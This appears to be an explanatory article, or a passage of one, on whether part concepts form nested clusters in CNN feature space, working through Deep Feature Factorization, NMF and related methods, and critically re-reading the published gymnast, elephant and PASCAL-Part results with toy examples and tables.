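# Do part concepts form hierarchies in the feature space of convolutional networks?

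## What it means for body, limbs and arms to be nested clusters

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image model whose layers each apply the same learned filters at every position of a picture. Many CNNs are classifiers, which assign a photograph a label such as "keyboard" or "scuba diver". Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the pixels and the label, to find out what it has learned. They look for knowledge of object parts, among other things. A classifier learns from labels for whole pictures, so it is far from obvious that its activations should separate arms from legs, let alone arrange such parts in a hierarchy.

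Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, reported that part concepts form hierarchies in the feature space of convolutional networks. Their method, Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), sorts a network's activations into clusters, groups whose members are more alike to one another than to the rest. They wrote that the cluster for "body" contains a smaller cluster for "limbs", which divides into "arms" and "legs".

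The claim matters because the training labels contain no arms. The networks learned from the ImageNet challenge, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), each photograph carries one of 1,000 labels, and the organisers chose the labels so that none includes another. A list with "Pomeranian" on it, for example, cannot also have "dog". The organisers considered it infeasible to mark human body parts on so many pictures. Only three of the labels are kinds of people (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver), according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). "Gymnast", the subject of the best-known DFF example, is not on the list.

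The network had probably seen thousands of arms during training. People appear incidentally in ImageNet's pictures of pets, household objects and sports, and one of the 1,000 labels is "balance beam", whose photographs are likely to include a gymnast. But the network was given no labels for arms and no outlines showing where they were. If it groups arms with legs, and both with torsos, it learned to do so as a by-product of telling 1,000 categories apart, and a researcher could interpret its activations in terms of parts without first paying anyone to annotate them.

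### From an image to points in feature space

An image enters a CNN as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the grid it receives into another one, and later grids usually have fewer positions but many more numbers at each. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the output of a layer as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, the learned filter that produced the number. The numbers at one position, across all channels, are the feature vector of that position. In VGG-19, the classifier in the gymnast example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels at the deepest convolutional layer, which gives 196 feature vectors of 512 numbers each.

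A toy case is easier to follow. Suppose a layer has a grid of only 2 by 2 positions and three channels. The first channel responds to anything human, the second to long thin shapes and the third mostly to knees and feet. Two photographs of a gymnast, one standing and one in a handstand, might then give these invented values:

| Photograph | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
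| Standing | arm (9, 5, 1) | torso (9, 1, 0) | mat (0, 0, 1) | leg (9, 5, 3) |
| Handstand | leg (8, 5, 3) | torso (8, 1, 0) | arm (9, 4, 1) | mat (0, 1, 1) |

The words are there for the reader; the network has only the numbers. (Real channels are seldom this tidy.)

To compare photographs, Collins and colleagues stack all the feature vectors into one table with a row for every position of every image and a column for every channel, which here makes eight rows and three columns. Each row is a point in the layer's feature space, which has one dimension per channel. They call the table a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows doesn't change the factorisation. A patch's coordinates don't include its position in the photograph, so the standing gymnast's arm at the upper left and the handstanding gymnast's arm at the lower left end up as neighbours, one unit apart.

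The patch that a vector describes has softer edges than the grid suggests. The region of the image that can affect a given position is its receptive field, and in deep layers it is large. At VGG-19's deepest convolutional layer it is a square 252 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel input image. Most of that area has little influence, because a central pixel can affect the output along many paths through the layers and a peripheral one along very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in many cases the influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. In a plain stack of n convolutional layers, the width of the region with substantial influence grows with the square root of n, while the theoretical width grows with n. So a vector at the middle of a forearm mostly describes forearm, but a vector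 near the shoulder describes some mixture of arm, torso and whatever is behind them.

### Four things called a hierarchy

Papers on vision networks use "hierarchy" for several different arrangements, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The hierarchy Collins and colleagues describe is a nesting of clusters in the feature space of a single layer. Clusters are nested when each fine cluster lies inside one coarse cluster. In the toy table, the two arm vectors belong to a group of four limb vectors, and those four belong to a group of six body vectors.

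In any photograph of a whole person, the outline of an arm lies inside the outline of the body, whichever network processes it, even one with random filters. This spatial containment is a property of the picture, so it doesn't show how a network's vectors cluster in feature space. A network might respond to bare arms much as it responds to branches or the balance beam, as long thin objects. Its arm vectors would then cluster with beam vectors, even though every arm in the pictures lies within a body. Conversely, vectors from a close-up of a forearm can fall in an arm cluster nested within the body cluster, even though the picture has no body outline around the forearm.

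CNNs partly learn a different relation, the kind-of relation between categories such as sparrow and bird. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, tabulated which ImageNet classes trained networks mistake for which others, and reordered the table to put similar classes together. More than 98% of the mistakes fell into two blocks, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and the other of artifacts such as vehicles and devices, and each block contained smaller blocks. The networks were trained without the category tree, so the result lends some plausibility to the claim about parts by showing that a tree can emerge from flat labels. But it concerns mistakes about whole images, and a network could sort sparrows under birds and birds under animals without having a cluster for arms.

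The oldest use of "hierarchy" refers to the order of the layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 of their network responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects such as keyboards and dogs. A network that detected arms in layer 4 and bodies in layer 5 would have a hierarchy of this sort, but it could not be the kind claimed in 2018. Each layer has its own channels and therefore its own feature space, so clusters for arms and bodies can be nested only if both are in the same layer.

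### The claim as a prediction about distances

On their project page, Collins and colleagues describe the body cluster as splitting into limbs and midsection before the limbs split into arms and legs. Put in terms of distances, this means that arm vectors should lie closer to leg vectors than either lie to torso vectors, and that all three should lie closer to one another than to the background. Arms in different photographs should be closer still. The toy numbers satisfy all of this:

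| Pair of vectors | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|
| Same part, different photograph | 1.0 |
| Arm and leg | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Arm or leg, and torso | 3.2 to 5.1 |
| Any body part, and mat | 8.1 to 10.5 |

The nesting follows from the gaps between the rows. Joining every two vectors less than 1.5 apart produces four groups: arms, legs, torsos and mats. Raising the limit to 3 merges the arms and legs into a limb cluster. At 6 the torsos join them to form a body cluster, and the mats stay separate until the limit passes 8. If the vectors instead varied evenly from fingertip to shoulder to hip, arms might still be nearer to legs than to torsos on average, but there would be no distinct limb cluster, and any boundary drawn around one would be arbitrary.

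The ordering also has to hold across photographs and poses. Vectors from one picture share its lighting, background and leotard colour. If those dominate, the arm in the first photograph will be closer to the leg in the first photograph than to the arm in the second, and the clusters will group vectors by picture instead of by part. Zeiler and Fergus noted that CNNs have no explicit mechanism for matching a part in one image to the same part in another, and ran an early test of whether they do so anyway. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and measured how far the resulting changes in the activations disagreed in sign from dog to dog. In layer 5 the disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for patches covered at random. By layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared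 (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). The result suggests that CNNs match parts across photographs, but five dogs in one pose are weak evidence, and the test did not examine whether arms are grouped with legs.

The grouping of arms with legs is the most telling part of the prediction. Arms and legs both attach to the torso, which lies between them in most poses, so an arm vector near the shoulder has torso pixels in its receptive field and few or no leg pixels. If vectors were similar only because their patches overlapped, arms would be closer to torsos than to legs. Finding them closer to legs would suggest that the layer encodes something limbs have in common, such as being long, thin and jointed. In some poses, however, overlap alone could produce a "limb" cluster, as when a gymnast in a tuck wraps her arms around her legs. The body cluster is less surprising, since patches of one person share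 skin, clothing and surroundings.

The meaning of "closer" depends on the measure. Suppose a faint arm, perhaps in shadow, has the vector (4.5, 2.5, 0.5), with every number half that of the standing gymnast's arm. The straight-line distance between the two arms is 5.2, while the torso is only 4.1 from the gymnast's arm. But the angle between the two arm vectors is zero, because they point in the same direction. DFF describes each cluster by a direction in feature space and lets the strength vary from place to place, so the angle is the more natural choice. The two measures can give different trees, so anyone testing the prediction has to choose one beforehand.

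### How a body cluster can contain an arm cluster

The term "nested clusters" is still puzzling for body parts. When one cluster lies inside another, every member of the smaller cluster is a member of the larger one. Kinds nest this way, since every sparrow is a bird, but an arm is part of a body rather than a kind of body.

Psychologists have long distinguished "kind of" relations from "part of" relations. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, call a hierarchy of kinds a taxonomy and a hierarchy of parts a partonomy. Their example of a partonomy is the human body, with its head, trunk, arms and legs. Both relations run in only one direction and chain together, so both produce trees, but they support different inferences. If cars have wheels, then so does any kind of car, but the parts of a car need not have wheels. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* lists psychological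 studies that confused the two relations by including part-whole pairs among their examples of class inclusion.

Each point in the feature space describes a patch of an image, not a whole body, and the "body" cluster is the set of all vectors from patches that show some piece of a body. A patch of arm is also a patch of body, just as a sparrow is a bird. "The body cluster contains the arm cluster" is therefore a claim about sets of patches. It does not mean that the network represents a body as a thing composed of arms, legs and a torso.

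The 2018 chain mixes the two relations. A limb is part of a body, but an arm is a kind of limb. In both steps, one set of patches sits inside a larger one, so the nesting alone doesn't show which relation is involved.

More recent work has the same ambiguity between kinds and parts, and sometimes accepts it. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) place one concept above another when the first is nearly always active on the patches where the second is active. This rule allows both "leatherback turtle", a kind of turtle, and "turtle shell", a part of one, under "turtle". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) likewise treat "tennis racket" as a specific aspect of "tennis", and note that the field has no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy of features. So when the clusters for body, limbs and arms are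 nested, the description "part of" comes from the person who inspects and names them.

To establish the 2018 claim, a researcher has to extract clusters from a layer's feature vectors, identify the body part each one represents, and build a tree from them. They then have to measure how completely the fine clusters lie inside the coarse ones, using photographs that vary in person and pose. Finally, they have to run the same procedure on data that has clusters but no hierarchy, to check whether it produces a tree there too.

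## Factorising a layer's activations into parts

A layer's feature vectors come without labels, so the first job is to sort them into groups. DFF does this with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two much smaller ones. Collins and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a trained network, one of its layers, and a set of images with something in common, such as a gymnast.
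2. Run the images through the network and stack the layer's feature vectors into a matrix A, with one row per position and one column per channel.
3. Choose k, the number of factors.
4. Find a matrix H with k columns and a matrix W with k rows, both free of negative numbers, that make the product HW as close as possible to A. The measure of closeness is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of HW.
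5. Read each row of W as a factor, a direction in feature space. Cut each column of H back into one grid per image and enlarge the grids to the size of the photographs. These are the heat maps, which show how strongly the factor is present at each position.

Five photographs at VGG-19's deepest convolutional layer give an A of 980 rows and 512 columns, or about 500,000 numbers. With k = 3, H and W together hold only 4,476. So few numbers can approximate A well only if the same few patterns recur across positions and photographs. Each row of H lists how much of each factor to add together to approximate the activations at one position.

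### Two update rules and a tiny matrix

Finding the best H and W exactly is NP-hard, as Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, point out, so nobody has a fast method that works for every matrix. But holding W fixed turns the search for H into a convex problem, which has no false bottoms for a solver to get stuck in. The same is true of W when H is fixed. Solvers therefore alternate between the two. DFF uses a pair of rules that Lee and Seung published in 2000, and Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, supplies a guide to the proofs:

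Hᵢⱼ ← Hᵢⱼ × (AWᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (HWWᵀ)ᵢⱼ

Wᵢⱼ ← Wᵢⱼ × (HᵀA)ᵢⱼ / (HᵀHW)ᵢⱼ

The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. The top of each fraction comes from the data and the bottom from the current approximation, so an entry grows where the approximation is too small and shrinks where it is too large. At a perfect fit, every fraction equals 1. The rules only multiply non-negative numbers, so the entries stay non-negative. Neither rule can increase the squared error.

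In a small example with three patches and two channels, the first channel responds to anything human and the second to long thin shapes. The torso patch has activations (4, 0), the arm (4, 4) and the balance beam (0, 4). With k = 2, the factorisation starts with (2, 1) and (1, 2) as the rows of W and every entry of H equal to 1. The approximation is then (3, 3) for every patch, and the squared error is 22.

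For the torso, the row of AWᵀ is (4×2 + 0×1, 4×1 + 0×2), or (8, 4), and the matching row of HWWᵀ is (9, 9). The torso's coefficients therefore become 8/9 and 4/9, giving the first factor more weight. The same calculation gives the arm 12/9 of each factor and the beam 4/9 and 8/9. The error drops to 12.6. Updating W changes its rows to about (2.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.2) and lowers the error to 11.8. A second round of both updates lowers it to 6.4. Further rounds bring the smaller entries closer to zero until the factors point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the fit is exact.

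The lengths of the factors are arbitrary, because doubling a factor and halving its column of H leaves the product unchanged. When both factors are scaled to length 1, the torso has a coefficient of 4 in H for the first factor, the beam has 4 for the second, and the arm has 4 for each.

### Why non-negative numbers, and what PCA and k-means do instead

Many CNNs pass their activations through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero, so activations recorded after the ReLU meet NMF's requirement of non-negative input. NMF's factors and coefficients are also non-negative, which means that factors can only add. If a channel is zero in some patch, every factor with a large coefficient for that patch must be near zero in that channel, because no other factor can cancel its contribution. This pushes NMF towards factors that each use a limited set of channels.

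Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering are the usual alternatives. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that all three minimise the same squared error under different constraints. PCA requires the directions to be at right angles and allows negative numbers. K-means requires each row of H to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every vector belongs to exactly one group. On the three toy patches, with k = 2, they give:

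| Method | Two directions | Torso | Arm | Beam | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 2, −2 | 0 |
| K-means | (4, 2) and (0, 4) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 8 |
| NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 |

PCA here doesn't subtract the mean, as in the formula Collins and colleagues give. It fits the activations perfectly, but its second direction contrasts the torso with the beam, and it's hard to say what a patch with a coefficient of minus two on it contains. K-means has to group the arm with either the torso or the beam. Both choices give the same error, so whether the arm counts as human is arbitrary.

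Fel and Boutin's team also ran the three methods on the penultimate layers of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. For ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, they obtained:

| Method | Relative error (lower is better) | Share of coefficients at zero | Disagreement between data subsets (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

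The methods ranked in the same order on all three measures in the other two networks. NMF is slightly less accurate than PCA, but its directions are much more repeatable and sparser. Ruihan Zhang and colleagues also compared a range of such methods for Invertible Concept-based Explanation, which factorises a CNN's feature maps. In computational tests and experiments with human subjects, NMF did best on both interpretability (whether people could make sense of the concepts) and fidelity (how well the simplified model approximated the original).

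The parts that NMF finds are additive pieces of a vector, so the common description of NMF as a method that finds parts can be misleading here. If each vector were a whole photograph of a face, with one number per pixel, a piece could be a nose. In DFF, each number corresponds to a channel, so the pieces of an arm vector are properties such as "human" and "long and thin". Body parts show up in the heat maps only because arm patches and torso patches have different combinations of properties.

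A small squared error also doesn't mean that the network uses the factors in classification. *FACE (2025)* warns that plain NMF can produce concepts that seem meaningful to people but miss the features a model relies on. It adds a penalty when the classifier's predictions from HW differ from its predictions from A. The 2018 claim is about how vectors are arranged, so it could be true of clusters that the classifier ignores. But a researcher who wants to explain the network's decisions also needs to check that the factors preserve its predictions.

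### When a factor is a cluster

Collins and colleagues treat each factor as the centre of a cluster because NMF can be seen as a form of clustering. Ding, He and colleagues (2005) analysed this connection in *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means* and stressed the importance of orthogonality. Two non-negative columns of H can be orthogonal only if they are never both positive in the same row. If all the columns must be orthogonal, each position therefore belongs to at most one factor, and the factorisation clusters positions by direction.

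DFF doesn't impose the condition. In *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) write k-means as a matrix approximation in which membership is 0 or 1, then drop that restriction and let membership take any non-negative value. The approximation generally gets tighter, but the clustering becomes soft, meaning that a vector can belong to several groups at once, as the toy arm does. In the ResNet-50 comparison, k-means left 95% of the coefficients at zero, which implies about 20 concepts with one active per vector. NMF left 44% at zero, so a typical vector had non-zero coefficients for around 11 of the 20 concepts, though some of those coefficients may have been tiny.

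An NMF factor can lie at or beyond the edge of the data, whereas a k-means centre is the average of its cluster's members. For example, the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly reproduce two patches with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), although neither patch points in the same direction as either factor.

A simple way to check whether the factors behave like clusters is to scale them to equal length and compute the largest coefficient's share of the total loading at each position. The toy torso and beam score 1, and the arm scores 0.5. Calling the factors clusters is only slightly misleading if most positions score near 1. If many score near 1/k, the "clusters" mostly reflect the rule the researcher used to assign positions to factors.

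Soft membership also allows a hierarchy within a single fit. One factor could be active over the whole body and another only over the limbs, so the second heat map would lie inside the first. Collins and colleagues instead argue by comparing fits with different values of k.

### Layer, images and k

The choice of layer determines which distinctions can be found. In VGG-19, deeper convolutional blocks matched labelled parts better than earlier ones, although later layers within a block were not always better. However, the CRAFT paper argues that a classifier gradually merges the activations of images from the same class so that it can separate the classes at the end, and that distinct concepts blend together in the process. Arms and legs might form separate clusters in one layer and a single cluster two layers later. Trying every layer and reporting only the most body-like tree hides the other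 results, so it's better to fix the layer in advance or report them all.

The image set matters just as much. Squared error gives the most weight to large regions with strong activations, so a hand that fills one cell in 196 may never get its own factor. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that with k = 1 the single factor may capture the background instead of the object. Their gymnast photographs come from a collection in which each set was taken on one occasion, so a "torso" factor could partly represent the leotards. CRAFT uses images the model assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because keeping only the correct ones could hide the model's biases.

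There is no natural value of k, and the best choice depends on what the factors are for. In the DFF experiments, about 3 to 5 factors matched the labelled parts best. With more factors, they often became finer than the labels, for example by dividing a leg into ankle and thigh. *ConSim (2025)*, which scores explanations by how well they help a language model predict a classifier's output, tried seven values from 3 to 500. The best value was often very high, which the paper attributes to showing only the most important concepts. A tree built from k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore covers only a small part of the range.

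The k = 3 fit also knows nothing of the k = 2 fit. DFF computes each one from scratch, and nothing forces the factors of one to be subdivisions of the factors of the other. In the toy matrix the best single factor is (1, 1), with a loading of 4 on the arm and 2 on each of the other patches. At k = 2 that factor disappears and (1, 0) and (0, 1) replace it. (PCA behaves differently: its first two directions stay the same when it adds a third.)

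Groups found with different values of k can cut across one another. For example, if six vectors are evenly spaced along a line from hip to fingertip, k-means with k = 2 splits them into two groups of three. With k = 3 it makes three pairs, and the middle pair takes one vector from each of the earlier groups. Someone comparing the two results might still call the end groups "torso" and "hand" both times and see the middle group as a refinement.

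Since DFF doesn't enforce nesting, finding that the k = 3 clusters fall inside the k = 2 clusters would support the 2018 claim. The same finding wouldn't be informative for an algorithm that only splits existing groups, because its clusters always nest. But someone has to measure the nesting position by position. Comparing colours across heat maps isn't enough, because viewers infer the continuity from one row to the next themselves.

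### Starting points and repeatability

The two patches (3, 1) and (1, 3) also show that NMF solutions are not unique. The factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the patches exactly, with each patch a mixture of both factors. The factors (3, 1) and (1, 3) also fit them exactly, but each patch is then its own cluster and shares no factor with the other. Both solutions have zero squared error, so the error can't be used to tell whether the patches share parts.

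With larger matrices, the alternating updates can also stop at a local minimum, a fit that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. The random starting values determine which minimum they reach. Fel and Picard's team saw low variance between runs of CRAFT but caution that there is no formal guarantee of uniqueness. To improve stability and speed, FACE starts from values computed from the matrix by non-negative double singular value decomposition. That makes a result easier to reproduce, but a different starting rule might still lead to a different answer.

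*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the concepts extracted from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, change between runs. The study extracted 2,000 concepts with each method and repeated each extraction four times, changing only the random seed. It then paired the concepts from different runs as favourably as possible and averaged the cosine similarity within pairs, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. DINOv2's activations include negative numbers, so the study used two relatives of NMF. Semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the factors, scored 0.925, and Convex-NMF, which builds each factor as a mixture of data vectors, scored 0.933. A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, scored 0.542. However, the SAE accounted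 for 90% of the activations' variance, compared with 67% for Semi-NMF and 55% for Convex-NMF.

These scores somewhat overstate how consistent the NMF family's directions are between runs. In the same experiment, its 2,000 directions were crowded into a few dimensions, which makes a close match in another run easier to find by chance. Their stable rank (roughly, the number of dimensions that carry most of the weight) was 5 to 7, against 142 for the SAE. Results for 2,000 concepts across all of ImageNet are also weak evidence about three factors for five photographs. Still, the ranking agrees with the 2023 comparison, in which NMF's directions also stayed fairly stable when the data changed.

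*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation (2026)* trained SAEs from ten seeds per configuration on artificial data with known concepts. The seed could substantially change how well an SAE captured a concept, but the overall trends held. TCAV, a standard supervised method, finds a concept's direction by separating labelled examples of it from random reference images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors (2025)* reports that TCAV's results can also vary between runs, depending on the choice of reference images.

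These figures all describe individual directions, and a tree built from those directions is less stable than they are. If arms are only slightly closer to legs than to torsos, a small shift in each factor can reverse the order in which they merge. It is sensible to repeat every fit from ten or more starting points, keep the factors that recur, and check whether their nesting recurs too.

### CRAFT: factorising a concept again

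CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization), the best-known successor to DFF, builds its hierarchy differently. It takes random crops from the images that a model assigns to a class, such as "parachute". It runs each crop through the network, averages the activations over all positions to get one vector per crop, and applies NMF to these vectors to find concepts. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer into sub-concepts.

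A CRAFT tree and the gymnast tree support different claims. In the gymnast tree, a sub-cluster is a denser region inside a bigger region of the same layer's feature space, so its distance from its siblings and its parent can be measured. A CRAFT sub-concept is a direction in an earlier layer's feature space, so it has no distance to its parent and is linked to it only by the set of crops. CRAFT looks for sub-concepts only among crops it has already selected for the parent, which guarantees the nesting before the second factorisation begins. If "limb" crops divided into arms and legs, this would show that the earlier layer separates arms from legs, but not whether the later layer does, or whether the earlier layer has a limb cluster at all.

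Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to spot the one that came from a different concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Non-experts improved from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). In a second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a parent cluster and one of its sub-clusters, and chose the cluster it fitted better. Experts picked the sub-cluster 76.1% of the time and non-experts 75.0% (p < 0.001 for both).

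People find the sub-concepts coherent, and perhaps slightly more coherent than their parents. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because a sub-cluster is a narrower selection of crops, and a crop usually seems to fit better with its closest neighbours than with a broader collection. Splitting a smooth range of crops at an arbitrary point could produce much the same preference. A fairer test would compare the sub-cluster with an equally small group of crops drawn from the same parent by some other rule.

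## What the 2018 experiments found

The evidence for the chain from body to limbs to arms comes from iCoseg, a collection of 38 sets of photographs built for co-segmentation, the task of outlining an object that several photographs share. Each photograph comes with an outline of its set's main object. Collins and colleagues picked five sets, ranging from 5 to 41 photographs: a gymnast, elephants, the Taj Mahal, the pyramids and the Statue of Liberty. They divided the outlines into parts and marked some background objects, such as the camels near the pyramids. Then they ran the photographs through VGG-19 and factorised the activations of its deepest convolutional layer with k from 1 to 4.

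In their description of the gymnast's heat maps, a single factor covers most of her body. With two factors, one covers her midsection and the other her limbs. A third factor separates arms from legs, and a fourth covers the balance beam. The leg factor still covers her legs when their position changes between photographs, and the researchers take this as a sign that the network represents legs regardless of pose. The elephants are similarly divided into legs, torso, back and head. From this the researchers infer a hierarchy of clusters in feature space, though their project page says only that the first cluster "qualitatively" corresponds to the body.

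### How a factor gets its label and score

The paper also reports scores, which depend on how Collins and colleagues turned each heat map into a named region. For each factor, they pooled the heat map values from all the photographs in a set, then made a mask by setting pixels below the 75th percentile to 0 and the rest to 1. They computed each part's coverage, the share of its pixels that fall inside the mask, and named the factor after every part with coverage above 0.5. A factor that covers most of the arms and most of the head is called "arm/head". The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the mask and the named parts, which is their overlap divided by their combined area.

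The percentile fixes the size of the masks. Barring ties, a quarter of the values lie above the 75th percentile, so each mask covers about a quarter of the set's pixels, whether k is 1 or 4. (If more than three quarters of the values were exactly zero, the cut-off would be zero and the mask would cover everything.) The best possible score then depends on how much of the photographs a part fills:

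| Share of pixels the part fills | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.63 |
| 50% or more | none, since coverage can't exceed 0.5 |

A heat map could locate a hand perfectly and still score close to zero, because the cut-off makes the mask much larger than the hand. A mask can also easily get the label of a small part, because coverage measures how much of the part lies in the mask, regardless of how far the mask extends beyond it. For example, a mask centred on the arms also gets the label "head" if it covers most of the face.

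The equal mask sizes cause a bigger problem for the hierarchy claim, because a mask for arms can lie inside a mask for limbs only if the two are identical. The heat maps might nest before the cut-off is applied, but the labels and scores both come from the masks.

### The gymnast and the other four sets

These are the published labels and scores for all five sets, without any post-processing:

| Set | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
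|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnast | whole 0.43 | torso/waist 0.35; arm/leg/head 0.20 | torso/waist 0.38; arm/head 0.22; leg 0.33 | torso/waist 0.40; torso/arm/head 0.33; leg 0.37; background 0.14 |
| Elephants | whole 0.65 | torso/back/head 0.59; torso/leg 0.35 | back/head 0.46; torso 0.25; leg 0.21 | torso/back/head 0.58; head 0.36; torso 0.20; leg 0.16 |
| Taj Mahal | whole 0.41 | dome 0.33; tower/building 0.46 | dome 0.40; building 0.45; tower 0.13 | dome 0.43; building 0.72; tower 0.16; background 0.08 |
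| Statue of Liberty | whole 0.49 | torso 0.36; torch/base/head 0.28 | torso 0.39; torch/head 0.23; base 0.14 | torso 0.39; torch/head 0.26; base 0.40; background 0.44 |
| Pyramids | whole 0.57 | pyramid 0.56; animal 0.36 | pyramid 0.55; animal 0.36; background 0.27 | pyramid 0.52; animal 0.37; background 0.27; person 0.12 |

The middle factor in the chain is called "limbs" in the text and "arm/leg/head" in the table. It fits its label worse than the other factors in the chain, and its score of 0.20 is the lowest of the ten at k = 2. The size of the masks doesn't explain the low score, because the later scores for "leg" (0.37) and "arm/head" (0.22) are possible only if those parts fill at least 9% and 5% of the pixels. A good mask for all of them together could probably have reached 0.6.

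The two gymnast factors at k = 2 might instead be "edge of the body" and "interior of the body". In *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) ran k-means with four clusters on VGG-19 features from inside objects' outlines. Where a receptive field straddled two or more parts, the clusters sometimes followed the boundaries between regions instead of the parts. Arms, legs and heads are narrow, so almost every patch of them includes some of the body's outline, while a patch from the middle of the torso may include none. This would explain how the head was grouped, but not the later separation of arms from legs. It would be easy to check, since an edge factor should also be strong along the sides of the torso.

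At k = 4, the "arm/head" factor becomes "torso/arm/head". A finer cluster should have no parts that its parent lacks, but this one has gained the torso, which the "torso/waist" factor also includes. Both masks must cover more than half of the torso, so they overlap there. The same happens with the elephants, where "back/head" at k = 3 becomes "torso/back/head" at k = 4, alongside separate factors for "head" and "torso".

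These changes don't refute the hierarchy, because a factor either passes the threshold for a label or doesn't get it at all. If the gymnast's arm factor covered 49% of her torso at k = 3 and 51% at k = 4, its label would change even though its coverage had barely changed. The score would also jump, because the newly labeled torso pixels would count as overlap. The coverage values would show whether the changes were this small, but the table gives only the labels that passed the threshold.

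The Taj Mahal fits the claim much better. Its "tower/building" factor divides into "tower" and "building", while the dome stays separate. The Statue of Liberty fits nearly as well, with "torch/base/head" dividing into "torch/head" and "base". But both are rigid monuments whose parts always have the same neighbours. The gymnast and the elephants bend, so they are a harder test of whether the network recognises a part in a new arrangement, and their labels are less tidy.

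In the pyramids set, the factors separate a pyramid from an animal and later from a person. These are different objects in one scene, so the set tells us little about parts. It does show that increasing k doesn't always subdivide an existing factor, and the gymnast's beam is another example. According to the text, all three factors at k = 3 lie on the gymnast's body, so the beam that appears at k = 4 isn't part of any of them and doesn't fit in a tree that starts from "body". One could add a "scene" cluster above the body, but the top of the tree was supposed to be the single factor at k = 1, which the text describes as the gymnast.

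The scores need some caution because two of them conflict if every mask covers exactly a quarter of the pixels. At k = 4, the statue's base scores 0.40, so it must fill at least 10% of the pixels. At k = 3, another mask covers more than half of the same base, so the overlap is over 5% of the pixels and the combined area is under 30%. That should give a score of at least 0.17, but the published score is 0.14. For both scores to be right, the k = 3 mask would have to be about a fifth larger than the k = 4 mask. Calculating the cut-off on the coarse heat maps and applying it after enlargement might produce a difference of that size. The limits worked out above are therefore approximate.

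DFF also outlined whole objects, but only roughly. On the gymnast, it scored 0.43, while an earlier unsupervised method scored 0.94. Collins and colleagues raised DFF's score to 0.52 by refining the heat maps with a conditional random field (CRF), a post-processing step that lines regions up with edges in the photograph. On the elephants, the refined version scored 0.76, slightly higher than the best earlier method.

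### Larger and more varied sets

Stronger evidence would come from parts that recur across unrelated photographs. Collins and colleagues looked for them in PASCAL-Part, a collection with hand-drawn part outlines for 16 classes of object and, after filtering, 104 to 675 photographs per class. For cows and horses they fitted three factors. They named each factor after looking at the heat maps of only five photographs out of about 140, and applied the names to the rest. The comparison is with a supervised model that has built-in assumptions about the size, hierarchy and symmetry of parts:

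| Part | DFF | DFF with CRF | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, head | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Cow, neck and torso | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Cow, leg | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Horse, head | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Horse, neck and torso | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Horse, leg | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

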